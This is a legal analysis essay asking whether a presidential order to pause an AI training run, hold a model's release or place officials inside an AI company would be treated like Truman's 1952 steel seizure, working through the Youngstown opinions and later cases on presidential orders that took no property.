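# Whether an executive order to pause AI training counts as a seizure

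## The steel seizure and three orders that stop short of it

The Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. et al. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading American decision on how far a president may act without Congress. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman faced a national steel strike and ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The Court ruled that Truman had no power to do this, because no statute allowed it and nothing in the Constitution gave him the power directly.

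A president could try ordering an AI company to stop building or selling a dangerous model while letting it keep its buildings, computers and software. That looks much milder than a seizure, but no court has decided whether the 1952 rule covers such an order.

Truman acted by executive order, and a president who wanted to halt AI training would probably do the same. An executive order is a signed, written instruction from the president, normally addressed to executive branch officials, and Congress does not vote on it. It can bind a private company only to the extent that a statute or the Constitution gives the president power over that company. The steel companies challenged Truman's order in court on that point.

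### Fifty-five days in 1952

The steel dispute began in late 1951 over the terms of new union contracts. On 18 December the United Steelworkers gave notice that they would strike when the old contracts ran out at the end of the month. Federal mediators failed to settle the dispute, and on 22 December Truman sent it to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend a settlement but not impose one. The mills kept running while the Board worked. It reported in March 1952, but the two sides still could not agree, and on 4 April the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

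Truman blamed the owners in his statement of 8 April (Truman Library, 1952), complaining that the companies had never really bargained and had refused any change in wages while making very high profits. That night, a few hours before the deadline, he signed Executive Order 10340. He justified the order by saying that nearly every weapon contained steel and that a stoppage would endanger the soldiers fighting in Korea. Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, immediately issued his own orders taking possession of the mills and called on the president of each company to serve as operating manager for the United States.

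Little else had to change. Under section 4 of the Truman Library's copy of *Executive Order 10340*, the managements kept working and kept collecting and paying out money in their companies' names. Section 5, which the legal site FindLaw prints with the justices' opinions, kept the companies' existing rights and obligations in force and let them go on paying dividends and bond interest. So on Wednesday the managers began running the mills for the United States instead of the shareholders, with the same staff and account books as on Tuesday.

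Possession still gave the government some power over the mills. Sections 4 and 5 both began with an exception that kept business going as usual only until Sawyer decided otherwise, and section 3 let him set the workers' conditions and their pay, which was what the dispute was about. Time's *Deadlock in Steel* reports that Sawyer told a television audience he hoped to hand the mills back before long. When talks between the companies and the union broke down again, he reluctantly announced that he would grant at least part of what the Board had recommended, a package of 26.1 cents in wages plus a union shop (a rule that workers must join the union). Before he could do so, the Supreme Court took the case on 3 May and barred him from changing the terms of employment in the meantime unless the companies and the union agreed. The most famous seizure in American constitutional law was therefore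 close to nominal inside the mills while it lasted, even though the order had given Sawyer real power over them.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. Government lawyers relied on inherent power, meaning power that the president claims directly from the Constitution, and did not claim that any statute authorised the seizure. A district judge ruled for the companies on 30 April and ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. Truman had reported to Congress twice, and Congress had done nothing. The Supreme Court heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled against him by six votes to three on 2 June. The final judgment came 55 days after Truman signed the order. That is extremely fast for a constitutional case, but a 90-day order signed the same evening would still have had five weeks left.

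### What the Court decided

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act of Congress gave it. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and described the procedure in one of the statutes as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, while drafting the Taft-Hartley Act on labour relations, Congress had also voted down an amendment that would have allowed seizures like Truman's to deal with emergency strikes.

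That left the Constitution as the only possible source of authority. Black held that the president's command of the armed forces does not allow him to take private property at home to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. The president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not authorise the seizure either, because that duty presupposes a law someone else has made. Black thought Truman's order resembled a statute, because it gave reasons for a policy, laid the policy down as a rule, and authorised an official to write further regulations under it. Congress could have done all of this, but the president could only recommend such a law or veto it. Black added that even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without permission from Congress, Congress had not lost its lawmaking power as a result.

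Five other justices agreed with the result, and each wrote separately. Lawyers now cite one of those opinions, by Justice Robert Jackson, more than Black's. Jackson had advised a president himself, as Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, and he thought that presidential power rises and falls with what Congress has done. He offered what he called a "somewhat over-simplified grouping" of cases into three categories:

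1. The president acts with the approval of Congress, express or implied. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus whatever Congress can hand over. Jackson's example was *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which Congress had authorised Roosevelt to ban arms sales to two South American countries at war.
2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The president must rely on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where events may settle the matter more than legal theory does. During the Civil War Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a judge review his detention. The Constitution allows suspension in some circumstances and does not specify who may order it. Congress ratified what Lincoln had done in 1863.
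3. The president acts against the will of Congress, express or implied. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress had no say in the matter at all. Jackson cited Roosevelt's attempt to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which the Court rejected in 1935 because Congress had restricted such dismissals. Later courts have cut back that ruling, but it still shows what Jackson had in mind.

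He then classified the steel seizure by elimination. The government conceded that Congress had not authorised it, which ruled out the first category. The government therefore couldn't rely on the many precedents in which judges had described presidential power in sweeping terms but the president had acted under a statute. Congress had laid down three procedures for getting supplies or protecting the economy, and Truman had used none of them, which ruled out the twilight zone. That left the third category, where he found the seizure invalid.

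Congress had legislated repeatedly on seizure by 1952, but it has done very little on AI. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) noted in September that the United States had no safety laws specific to AI and that lawmakers had not attempted a comprehensive statute. Government lawyers defending a halt to AI training would therefore argue that it falls in Jackson's second category. The company's lawyers would look, as Jackson did, for older statutes in which Congress had already chosen another way to deal with the problem.

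### Three orders to an AI company

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips process data and adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights and the model's design together make up the working model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Engineers save copies of the weights at intervals during the run, so they can usually stop and resume from the last saved copy. A release makes the finished model available to other people. A company can offer the model through its own servers, where it can still switch the model off, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which nobody can undo.

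Now suppose that a president directs the Secretary of Commerce to issue one of these commands to an AI company:

- Order A is a halt order. The company must stop one named training run for 90 days.
- Order B is a release hold. The company has finished a model and may not release it until officials approve.
- Order C is a placement order. The company must admit resident officials, who can veto its decisions about training and release.

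None of them is a possessory seizure, in which the government takes legal possession or operating control of a business as Truman did.

| | Truman's order | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the property? | The government has possession, the companies keep title | The company | The company | The company, with officials on the premises |
| Who makes operating decisions? | Company managers, until Sawyer directs otherwise | The company, except on the named run | The company, except on release | The company, unless an official vetoes |
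| Who bears profit and loss? | Company accounts and dividends continue, with compensation in dispute | The company | The company | The company |
| What happens on refusal? | Sawyer can run the mills through other people | The government needs a court order, a statutory penalty or force | As in A, but too late once the weights are public | As in A, and the officials may find the door locked |

The top row is the best argument for treating the three AI orders more lightly than Truman's, because under each of them the company keeps what it had the day before. Governments routinely tell businesses to stop doing things, and hardly anyone calls a closed restaurant kitchen or a grounded aircraft a seizure. But the comparison is flawed because the inspector who closes the kitchen acts under a statute, which Truman did not have.

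On the second row, the gap between the steel seizure and the orders narrows, and for order C it nearly closes. Sawyer left the managers in charge but kept the right to step in, and resident officials with a veto would do the same. However, Sawyer could command as well as forbid, and he was getting ready to raise wages over the owners' objections. The officials could only block decisions; at least on paper, they could not make the company train a particular model or sell it to a particular customer. In practice, a person who can refuse every important decision can ask for a good deal in return for not refusing, and a chief executive under order C might well have less freedom than a steel executive had in May 1952. Order A interferes far less. It removes one decision for 90 days, and a company that stopped the named run and began a near-copy under a new name the next morning would arguably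 have complied. Officials who noticed this would soon want someone inside the building, which is how an order like A could grow into an order like C.

The AI orders could hurt a company financially more than the table suggests. A mill under Sawyer kept selling steel, but a model under order B earns nothing from customers, and because the hold has no end date, it could cost the company more than a 90-day halt would. The company could still use the model for its own work, unless the order forbade that too. Under order A, the saved weights survive and the chips can do other jobs, so the main loss is time, which matters a great deal if the company's rivals have not stopped. Measured by what the owner can no longer do with its property, nominal possession in 1952 was in some ways gentler than the AI orders, because Truman and the owners both wanted the mills to keep running, though the owners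 wanted to run them on their own terms, while the AI orders forbid what the company wants to do.

Possession makes the most practical difference when an owner refuses to cooperate. Once the government possesses a business, it can put in another manager or send troops. ABA Journal's *Truman seizes steel mills* describes how 30 soldiers with rifles marched into the Chicago headquarters of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order company, on the evening of 26 April 1944 to enforce a takeover that Roosevelt had ordered. The management had ignored an order from the National War Labor Board to recognise a union. The board's order took no property, and the government took possession as a penalty for disobeying it.

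A president who issues order A, B or C needs a way to enforce it if a company refuses to comply. He cannot create a crime or a fine by himself, since that takes an act of Congress. He could ask a judge for an injunction, but the judge would want to know what law the company was breaking. He could threaten the company's government contracts. He could also send people to switch off the computers and guard the door, but then the order would no longer stop short of possession.

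Whether a court calls one of these orders a seizure could settle three practical matters. If the 1952 rule applies even when the government doesn't take possession of property, the president needs a statute. If the order amounts to a taking under the Fifth Amendment, the government owes the company money. If it is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and their property against unreasonable searches and seizures, officials may need a warrant. These are separate bodies of law with some shared terms, so a court could easily say yes on one and no on the other two.

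### No halt so far

As of 5 December 2026, no president has publicly ordered a company to stop a training run. The latest AI orders listed on the White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* concern innovation and security (June 2026), a national policy framework (December 2025) and a programme called the Genesis Mission (November 2025), and none of them halts training.

President Donald Trump has firmly opposed a pause. In September 2026 the heads of three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, backed a coordinated slowdown. Garekar reported that Trump dismissed the idea as "a hoax". He responded to that month's alarm over AI safety failures with a one-page accord, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September and which he called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed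 up the accord as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves, though the text leaves room for later laws or regulations.

His order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of new models. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), nothing in the testing section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. That wording would be awkward for government lawyers defending order B, but it would not defeat their case, because a president can replace one executive order with another at any time. The closest the administration has come to a binding stop was later that June, when it blocked two finished Anthropic models for a couple of weeks under export control law.

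Pressure for a real pause now comes mostly from Congress. On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency from the Senate floor. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that only the president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act, so the speech did not change the law. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. The Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and he plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

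## What the 1952 opinions say about possession

The Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) contains seven opinions, including the dissent. All of them concerned a seizure, so no justice had to decide what a president may do by command alone. A hypothetical case helps show which of their reasons depend on Truman having taken the mills. Suppose that on 8 April 1952 he had instead forbidden the steelworkers to strike for 90 days. Every mill would have stayed with its owner, and private people would have been ordered to stop doing something temporarily. This is the nearest 1952 equivalent of order A, the 90-day halt to a training run. If a justice's reasoning would have invalidated the no-strike order too, that reasoning did not depend on possession.

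### Lawmaking, and who pays

Black's reasoning would have invalidated an order that banned the strike without taking the mills, because he objected that Truman was making law. He listed what Congress could have done instead: take private property for public use, regulate relations between employers and employees, write rules to settle labour disputes, and fix wages and working conditions. Only the first involves taking anything, and a ban on striking is plainly a rule for settling a labour dispute. The other items were relevant to the case, since Truman's order had told Sawyer to set the workers' pay and conditions.

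A halt order would look at least as much like a statute as Truman's order did. It would probably open with reasons (the model is dangerous), set a rule (the run must stop) and leave the details to an official. Black treated Truman's order as lawmaking even though it applied to the companies on an attached list. That would weaken a government argument that a command to one company about one run is too particular to be a law.

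Government lawyers could quote some narrower language from Black's opinion. In discussing the president's military powers, Black denied that the president could "take possession of private property" to keep production going, and he concluded that "this seizure order cannot stand". Those sentences describe the case in front of him, and his explanation of why the order failed doesn't depend on them.

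Douglas joined Black's opinion and added an argument that does depend on possession. He wrote that seizing a plant, even for a week or a month, is a taking under the Fifth Amendment, and that the government must pay for what it takes. Only Congress can raise the money, so only Congress can authorise a seizure or make one lawful afterwards. This argument is the best basis in the text of the Constitution for treating a halt order more lightly than a seizure. It doesn't apply to a no-strike order, which takes no plant and leaves the government with nothing to pay for. Nor does it apply to order A, unless a court decides that a halt is itself a taking.

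Douglas made a second argument against the government. He wrote that laws need sanctions, and that these include fines and imprisonment as one type and seizure of property as another. In his view, the legislature must decide whether to impose sanctions and have the courts enforce them. Seizure is only one example of a sanction, and a halt order backed by a real penalty would be another. He also warned that although a kindly president was using the power to raise wages, a later one might use it to hold wages down and "regiment labor". His objection would probably have been just as strong if that later president had acted by decree instead of seizure.

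The dissenters thought the compensation argument proved little. Vinson answered that if the seizure was otherwise lawful, the Fifth Amendment guaranteed the owners compensation but did not bar the seizure. *Justice Douglas on Public Purpose and Federal Eminent Domain in Youngstown* (Blackman, 2015) draws on an article by the legal scholar Will Baude to question whether even Congress could have seized steel mills across the country, because a power that large may be more than Congress can infer from the powers the Constitution lists. If he is right, seizure is a very unusual act, and a ruling against it is weaker evidence about ordinary commands. But Black considered Congress's power to adopt Truman's policies "beyond question", and no other justice disputed it. Blackman's point could help a president only if a court reopened that premise of the 1952 decision.

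### Jackson on deprivation without law

Jackson's three categories sort presidential acts by what Congress has done and don't depend on whether property was taken. He came closest to the question of possession when he discussed the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. He paired that duty with the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which bars the government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law". He read the two clauses together to mean that the government's authority reaches as far as there is law, and that private people have a right that it go no further.

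Deprivation covers more than loss of possession. A worker forbidden to strike loses some liberty, and a company forbidden to use its chips for a particular run loses some of the use of its property, even though it keeps the chips. The passage suggests a broad rule but doesn't establish one, because Jackson didn't say what counts as a deprivation and was responding to a claimed power to seize property.

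Jackson put a more useful precedent in a footnote. On 6 March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed a "Bank Holiday", which closed the country's banks. The owners kept their banks but had to stop doing business, so the proclamation was a halt order. Jackson pointed out that it relied "expressly and solely" on a 1917 statute, not on any constitutional power of the president. Vinson correctly cited the same proclamation as an example of presidential initiative, but the 1952 dispute was about legal authority, and on that question Jackson had the stronger argument. The episode doesn't prove that Roosevelt needed the statute, since he may have relied on it only out of caution.

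Jackson's wider worry was about emergency powers in general rather than the seizure of factories. He suspected that the framers left out such powers because they "would tend to kindle emergencies". His chief example was Germany between the wars, where the president could suspend individual rights when public order was in danger, and where governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years. He also thought that an American president had little need of such a power because Congress grants emergency powers so readily. In 1939 the attorney general had counted 99 statutes that did so. If no current emergency statute covers AI training runs, a president who orders a halt to them can plead necessity more convincingly than Truman could, though Jackson would have told the president to ask Congress for one.

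Possession does matter at one step in Jackson's reasoning, when he identifies the subject on which Congress had acted. He put Truman's order in the third category because Congress had not left "seizure of private property an open field". A judge reviewing an order to halt AI training would also have to define the field. If the field is stopping AI training, Congress has passed almost no laws on it, and the order belongs in the middle category. If it is emergency control of private industry, Congress has legislated many times and usually attached conditions. Jackson gave no method for choosing between a narrow definition and a broad one, and I expect both sides to fight hard over the choice.

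### What Congress refused in 1947

Frankfurter and Burton rested their votes on the history of the labour laws. Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorised the government to seize factories, railways or similar facilities, always with limits such as an end date or a defined emergency. During the debate over the Taft-Hartley Act, which came with the telephone and coal strikes of 1946, a House amendment to let the president seize any industry facing a curtailment of production lost by more than three to one. Frankfurter summed up the resulting law as an instruction to the president: "You may not seize. Please report to us". Burton thought the most significant feature of the Act was that it did not authorise seizure.

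Congress's refusal to authorise seizure is not direct evidence about other commands. In labour disputes, though, Congress had refused more than seizure. Burton's footnotes include Senator Robert Taft's explanation that the sponsors had not wanted to fall back on compulsory arbitration, "or to seizure, or to any other action". The Act also had its own stop order, under which the president could appoint a board of inquiry and then have the attorney general ask a federal judge to forbid a strike for up to 80 days.

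If Truman had banned the strike for 90 days by his own order, he would have bypassed the inquiry and the judge and exceeded the time limit by ten days. Frankfurter, Jackson, Burton and Clark would very probably have objected, even though nobody had lost possession of anything. A 1932 law had barred federal judges from issuing most injunctions in labour disputes, so Congress had to legislate to allow them. The fact that it did so doesn't show that it thought every stop order needs a statute.

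Frankfurter set aside the case in which no legislation bore on the president's claim, and the case of a seizure "only for a short, explicitly temporary period" that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Truman's order had no end date and let Sawyer decide when to return the mills. A 90-day halt to AI training resembles both of the cases Frankfurter set aside, so this is the most encouraging passage in the majority opinions for a president's lawyers. But it carries little legal weight, because he added that he would exceed his authority if he said anything about such cases. Burton likewise distinguished an emergency for which Congress has outlined no policy, and he left open what a president might do about an invasion or a threatened attack.

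Frankfurter also accepted that a president can gain a power through long practice that Congress knows about and never questions. His example was *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915), in which the Court let the president withdraw public land from private claims, as presidents had done 252 times over 80 years. He found only three seizures comparable to Truman's, all between June and December 1941. A president who halts a training run would have no such history to cite. The land in *Midwest Oil* also already belonged to the United States.

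Congress debated the seizure power at length in 1947 and voted it down, which sets a demanding standard for what counts as a refusal. The stalling of Sanders's pause bill falls far short of that standard. But if the next Congress debates giving the president a power to halt training and then rejects it, a president who orders a halt anyway will be much closer to Truman's position than one who did so today.

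### Clark, Vinson and acting before Congress does

Clark voted against Truman but did not join Black's opinion. He relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorised the navy to seize certain vessels sailing to French ports. The president's instructions also covered vessels sailing from them, and a naval officer seized one, the Flying Fish. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have been able to order such seizures if Congress had said nothing. But by granting a limited power, Congress had ruled out the wider one, so the president's instructions could not make the officer's act lawful.

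Clark concluded from this that the president must follow any procedure Congress has laid down for the type of crisis at hand, and that if there is none, his power to act "depends upon the gravity of the situation confronting the nation". Truman had not followed the procedures Congress had laid down. Clark noted that under the Selective Service Act the government could have ordered steel from the companies and taken over any mill that failed to deliver, and that it never explained why it hadn't. This might have been quick, since under a similar power in September 1918 officials served an order on a Pennsylvania factory and seized it the same day.

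Clark's rule doesn't depend on possession. Even a mild command is unlawful if it bypasses a procedure that Congress has prescribed, but if Congress has prescribed none, a grave enough emergency might justify even a seizure. Clark's reasoning therefore helps order A more than that of any other justice in the majority, unless the company's lawyers can find a statute that prescribes a procedure.

Vinson, writing for himself and Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, would have upheld the seizure. He argued that Congress had passed large programmes for military supply and price control, that a steel stoppage would have wrecked them, and that Truman had promised to accept whatever Congress decided. He compared the seizure to a stay, a court order that keeps things as they are until the court can rule. At first sight the comparison suits a halt order better than Truman's seizure, since pausing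 a training run for 90 days comes closer to keeping things as they are than taking over most of the steel industry did.

Vinson quoted a 1914 government brief by John W. Davis, who argued the steel companies' case in 1952. The brief said the president may have a duty to act "in ways short of making laws or disobeying them", wording that seems to fit orders short of seizure.

Vinson's dissent would give only limited help to a president who halts AI training. Vinson stressed that Truman was protecting existing laws and was not acting "solely on the basis of his own notions of the public welfare". To rely on the dissent, a president who stops a training run would have to name the laws that the run was about to undermine. Davis's phrase also assumes an answer to the hard question of whether a binding command to a private company makes law.

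### Two readings of the decision

A lawyer defending order A would read the 1952 decision narrowly:

1. Truman ordered an official to take possession of private businesses, and the Court ruled on that order.
2. Taking property creates a duty to pay, and only Congress can provide the money.
3. Congress had repeatedly regulated seizures and had refused this one in advance.
4. A halt order takes nothing into possession, and Congress has never refused the president a power to issue one.
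5. The 1952 rule therefore doesn't control, and a court should review the halt more leniently, with an eye to the danger and to how little the order demands.

The company's lawyer would read it broadly:

1. Every presidential order needs a source in a statute or in the Constitution.
2. The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and lets the president recommend laws and veto them.
3. A president who binds private people to a rule of his own choosing is making law, whatever the rule tells them to do.
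4. A halt order binds a private company to such a rule.
5. The president therefore needs a statute, unless one of his own constitutional powers covers the order.

The narrow reading is sound up to its last step. Even if the 1952 case doesn't forbid the order, the president would still need a source of power to issue it. The broad reading is weakest at its third step, because several justices who joined Black's opinion avoided that claim in their own opinions. Its last step is also open to argument about what the president's own powers include, particularly if he describes the model as a military threat.

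### Why a milder order is not automatically lawful

Defenders of a halt can't establish that a president has the power to order one by showing that it is milder than Truman's order. Someone who has a greater power often has the lesser powers it contains, but Truman did not have the greater power, and his lack of it doesn't show that a president has any other. Similarly, a man has no authority over his neighbour, so he may not take the neighbour's car or even order the neighbour to leave it in the garage for 90 days.

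A halt is also probably not a lesser form of seizure. The Selective Service Act let the president take over a plant that failed to fill government orders, so that it would produce what the armed forces needed. A power to keep a plant producing doesn't obviously include a power to shut down a working one. By the same logic, the company's lawyers can't argue that the Court forbade halts simply because it forbade a seizure. They need the broad reading to reach that conclusion.

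The order's mildness could still help the president in Jackson's middle category, where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory and judges have wide discretion. Clark would have looked at the gravity of the emergency, and Frankfurter thought a short, self-ending measure different enough to set aside. A judge weighing the emergency against the president's claim of power would also consider the size of that claim, and a 90-day pause on one named training run is a modest one. Even in the middle category, though, Jackson required the president to rely on "his own independent powers", so the government's lawyers would have to identify such a power before the order's modesty could make it easier to accept.

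*Executive Power in Youngstown's Shadows* (Bellia 2002) disputes the idea of a middle category in which presidential power grows or shrinks. In Bellia's view, the Constitution either gives the president a power or doesn't, and silence from Congress is at most evidence of what Congress believes about it. If so, a mild order needs a constitutional source just as much as a harsh one. That seems logically right. But Bellia also complains that courts tend to avoid the question and let presidential action stand while Congress is silent, and a president's lawyers would be counting on that. A modest, temporary order makes it easier for a reluctant judge to let it stand.

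### Counting the justices

| Justice | Joined Black's opinion? | Does the reasoning need a taking? | If Congress has been silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wrote it | No | The president may not make the rule himself |
| Douglas | Yes | The argument about payment does, the one about sanctions does not | As Black |
| Frankfurter | Yes, with reservations | No, it needs a refusal by Congress | Left open |
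| Jackson | Yes | No, it needs a conflict with Congress | Uncertain |
| Burton | Yes | No, it needs a procedure chosen by Congress | Left open |
| Clark | No, agreed with the result only | No, it needs a procedure chosen by Congress | Depends on the emergency |
| Vinson, Reed and Minton | No, dissented | No | The president may act to save existing laws until Congress decides |

The 1952 opinions give very little support to the idea that possession itself makes the difference. That idea rests on one argument by Douglas, who also made a broader one. The narrow reading has more support in a weaker form, in which the decision depended on a conflict with Congress that happened to be about seizure. Four justices in the majority reasoned that way.

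Five of the nine justices wrote or joined Black's opinion, which is a majority for the broad reading if joining is enough to count. But Bellia points out that Douglas was the only other justice who explicitly adopted the lawmaking argument in his own opinion. Jackson came close when he wrote that the president has no legislative power beyond recommendation and veto, so a generous count of the justices who made the argument themselves is three, including Black. Against the broad reading, Bellia finds that a majority of the nine either accepted that presidents have some implied powers or left the question open.

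A court's holding is its ruling and the reasoning needed to reach it. Later judges may find the court's comments on other matters persuasive but need not follow them. Read most narrowly, the 1952 holding is that a president may not seize steel mills to prevent a strike when neither a statute nor the Constitution gives him the power. The company's lawyers would include the lawmaking argument in the holding, because Black used it to decide the case in an opinion that five justices joined. The headnote in the Supreme Court's printed reports also lists that argument among the points decided, but headnotes are summaries and have no legal force.

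Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress*, a commentary on the Constitution, is more sceptical. It attributes the votes of four of the six justices in the majority to the clash with Congress, and it doubts that Black's opinion lays down a constitutional rule at all. A trial judge would have solid formal grounds for citing Black against order A, but the government could respectably argue that most of the majority had decided something narrower. Frankfurter's two reserved cases, Burton's remark about invasion, Clark's view of grave emergencies and Black's list of the other laws Congress could have passed are all comment.

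## How courts have treated presidential orders that took no property

Presidents have often issued orders that restricted private people without taking their property, and courts have ruled on enough of them to test the two readings of the 1952 decision. If the narrow reading is right, judges should treat these orders more leniently than seizures, rather than looking for authority in a statute or the Constitution as they did for the steel mills and as the broad reading would require.

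Most of the cases don't show which of the two readings is correct. Under either reading, a court would uphold an order that a statute authorised and strike down one that conflicted with a statute. A case that could distinguish the readings would involve a binding presidential order to a private company that took no property and that Congress had neither supported nor opposed. Such cases are very rare, because a president's lawyers can nearly always find some statute to cite. The judges' reasons are therefore better evidence than a count of wins and losses.

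### The power to protect

A president acting without a statute would probably first cite two cases from the 1890s. The first began in 1889, when the attorney general assigned a deputy marshal, David Neagle, to guard Justice Stephen Field. David Terry, a former California judge, had threatened Field's life. Terry attacked Field in a railway dining room, Neagle shot Terry dead, and California arrested Neagle for murder. A federal court could free him only if he had acted under a law of the United States, and no act of Congress provided bodyguards for judges.

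The Supreme Court freed David Neagle, a deputy marshal, in *In re Neagle* (1890). It held that the president's duty to execute the laws goes beyond the express terms of statutes and includes the protection "implied by the nature of the government". The Court also relied on a statute that gave marshals the same powers as local sheriffs.

*In re Debs* (1895) arose from the Pullman strike, in which railway workers refused to handle trains that carried Pullman sleeping cars. President Grover Cleveland's attorney general asked a federal court in Chicago to order the union's leaders to stop obstructing the railways and the mail. The court issued the order, and the union's president, Eugene Debs, went to jail for contempt after disobeying it. Although no statute clearly authorised the government's suit, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. It reasoned that the national government may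 clear obstructions from interstate commerce and the mail, and may seek a court order to do so instead of sending troops.

The idea behind these cases, which lawyers call the protective power, is that the president may defend the government's own people, property and functions without waiting for Congress. One could easily argue that a model able to break into federal networks threatens those functions, so the president may issue a halt order to stop a company from finishing it.

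Neither case goes that far. The orders in Neagle went to a government employee and imposed no duty on any business. Debs was a private citizen, but the order that bound him came from a judge, who could have refused to issue it, and the strikers were already stopping trains. A company that trains a model in its own data centre obstructs nothing. The protective argument would be much stronger if a half-trained model were already inside the Treasury's computers, since cutting it off would resemble Neagle's response to an attack already under way. But most halt orders would concern a model that might be dangerous later, and a power to forbid whatever might someday harm the government would have hardly any limit.

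In 1920, Woodrow Wilson's administration tried to stop a company's project without a statute. It sent navy ships to keep the telegraph company Western Union from landing an undersea cable at Miami, then asked a federal court in New York for an injunction. The judge refused in 1921, and the appeals court agreed. Congress soon passed a law requiring a presidential licence for such cables, and in 1922 the Supreme Court set aside the lower rulings at the parties' request, so they have little formal weight. The dispute is still a close match for order A, and the president lost in both courts that considered it, even though the cable's foreign connections gave him a better claim to act alone than he would have had over a purely domestic business.

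### Closing the banks in 1933

Franklin Roosevelt's bank holiday is the closest any presidential order has come to halting a whole industry, and Jackson and Vinson both cited it in the steel case. When Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, panicked depositors were withdrawing their money and most states had already closed or restricted their banks. On 6 March he ordered every bank in the country to suspend business through 9 March.

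Roosevelt relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 for the war with Germany. Section 5(b) let the president regulate foreign exchange and the export or hoarding of gold, silver and currency. In 1933 the country was at peace, and stopping a farmer in Iowa from cashing a cheque had little to do with foreign exchange. Roosevelt's predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had considered using the same section in his last days in office, but his attorney general thought the authority doubtful, and Hoover would not act unless Roosevelt agreed to support him. The best argument for Roosevelt's proclamation was that people were hoarding currency and gold, and closing the banks kept them from withdrawing more.

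Roosevelt had also called Congress into special session for 9 March, the day his order was due to expire. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act that day, after about 40 minutes of debate in the House. The first section approved and confirmed everything the president had done under section 5(b) since 4 March. The second extended the wartime power to any national emergency that the president declared. Roosevelt prolonged the holiday the same day, and banks began to reopen on 13 March. The Supreme Court never had to rule on whether the proclamation was valid before Congress approved it.

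The president's lawyers could cite this episode as proof that an industry-wide halt can work on very weak legal authority, at least for a few days, if the danger is obvious and Congress agrees. The company's lawyers would answer that Roosevelt relied on a statute, however doubtful, and got a better one before anyone could challenge the first in court. The 1917 Act also made it a crime to violate his order, and a president acting on inherent power alone has no such penalty to threaten.

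Roosevelt's timing would be hard to copy. His first order closed the banks for only four days, and Congress was in session on the fourth. Order A lasts 90 days, which is plenty of time for Congress to approve it, but also for the company to sue if Congress has not acted.

### When Congress lets a practice continue

Roosevelt won an explicit vote from Congress, but presidents more often have to argue that Congress consented by not objecting, an argument known as congressional acquiescence. Justice Frankfurter accepted a version of it in 1952, and the Supreme Court has twice upheld presidential orders on that basis.

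The first of those orders closed public land to oil prospectors. Congress had made federal oil land "free and open" to exploration and purchase in 1897. A land rush followed, and in 1909 the government warned that California's oil lands would soon be entirely in private hands (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*, 2013). On 27 September 1909, President William Howard Taft withdrew a large area in California and Wyoming from new claims. Six months later, William Henshaw and others entered a quarter section of the closed land in Wyoming, drilled a well and struck oil. They passed their interest to a group that included the Midwest Oil Company. The government sued to recover the land and to get an accounting for 50,000 barrels of oil.

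Taft's order went further than order A in one way, because it closed land that a statute had expressly opened. The Supreme Court still upheld it in *United States v. Midwest Oil Company* (1915). But the official summary of the case states that a citizen has "no private right in land which is the property of the people", so the order took away an opportunity rather than a right. The Court, in an opinion by Justice Joseph Lamar, decided the case "in the light of long continued practice" of such withdrawals. It left open whether a president could have withdrawn the land before any practice existed, and an order halting a training run would raise that question.

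*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is the case that best supports leniency toward presidential orders. After Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States. American companies with claims against Iran went to court to have some of that money set aside for them. One was Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran owed it more than three million dollars. The deal that freed the hostages in January 1981 required the United States to end such lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. The resulting presidential orders cancelled the companies' court-ordered holds on Iranian property, directed the transfer of the assets, and suspended the claims (Rehnquist 1981).

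Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk in 1952, found clear authority for the first two in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president control foreign-owned property during a declared emergency. No statute specifically authorised the third. The Supreme Court upheld it based on both the general character of the laws Congress had passed on international crises and a long history in which presidents settled Americans' claims against foreign governments and Congress accepted it.

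The Court let a president stop an American company from pursuing a lawsuit, though no statute specifically said he could. It also gave some weight to how mild the order was. Rehnquist supported his conclusion by noting that the companies could still seek their money from the tribunal. He treated Jackson's three categories as points along a spectrum, which helps a president who has only partial support from statutes.

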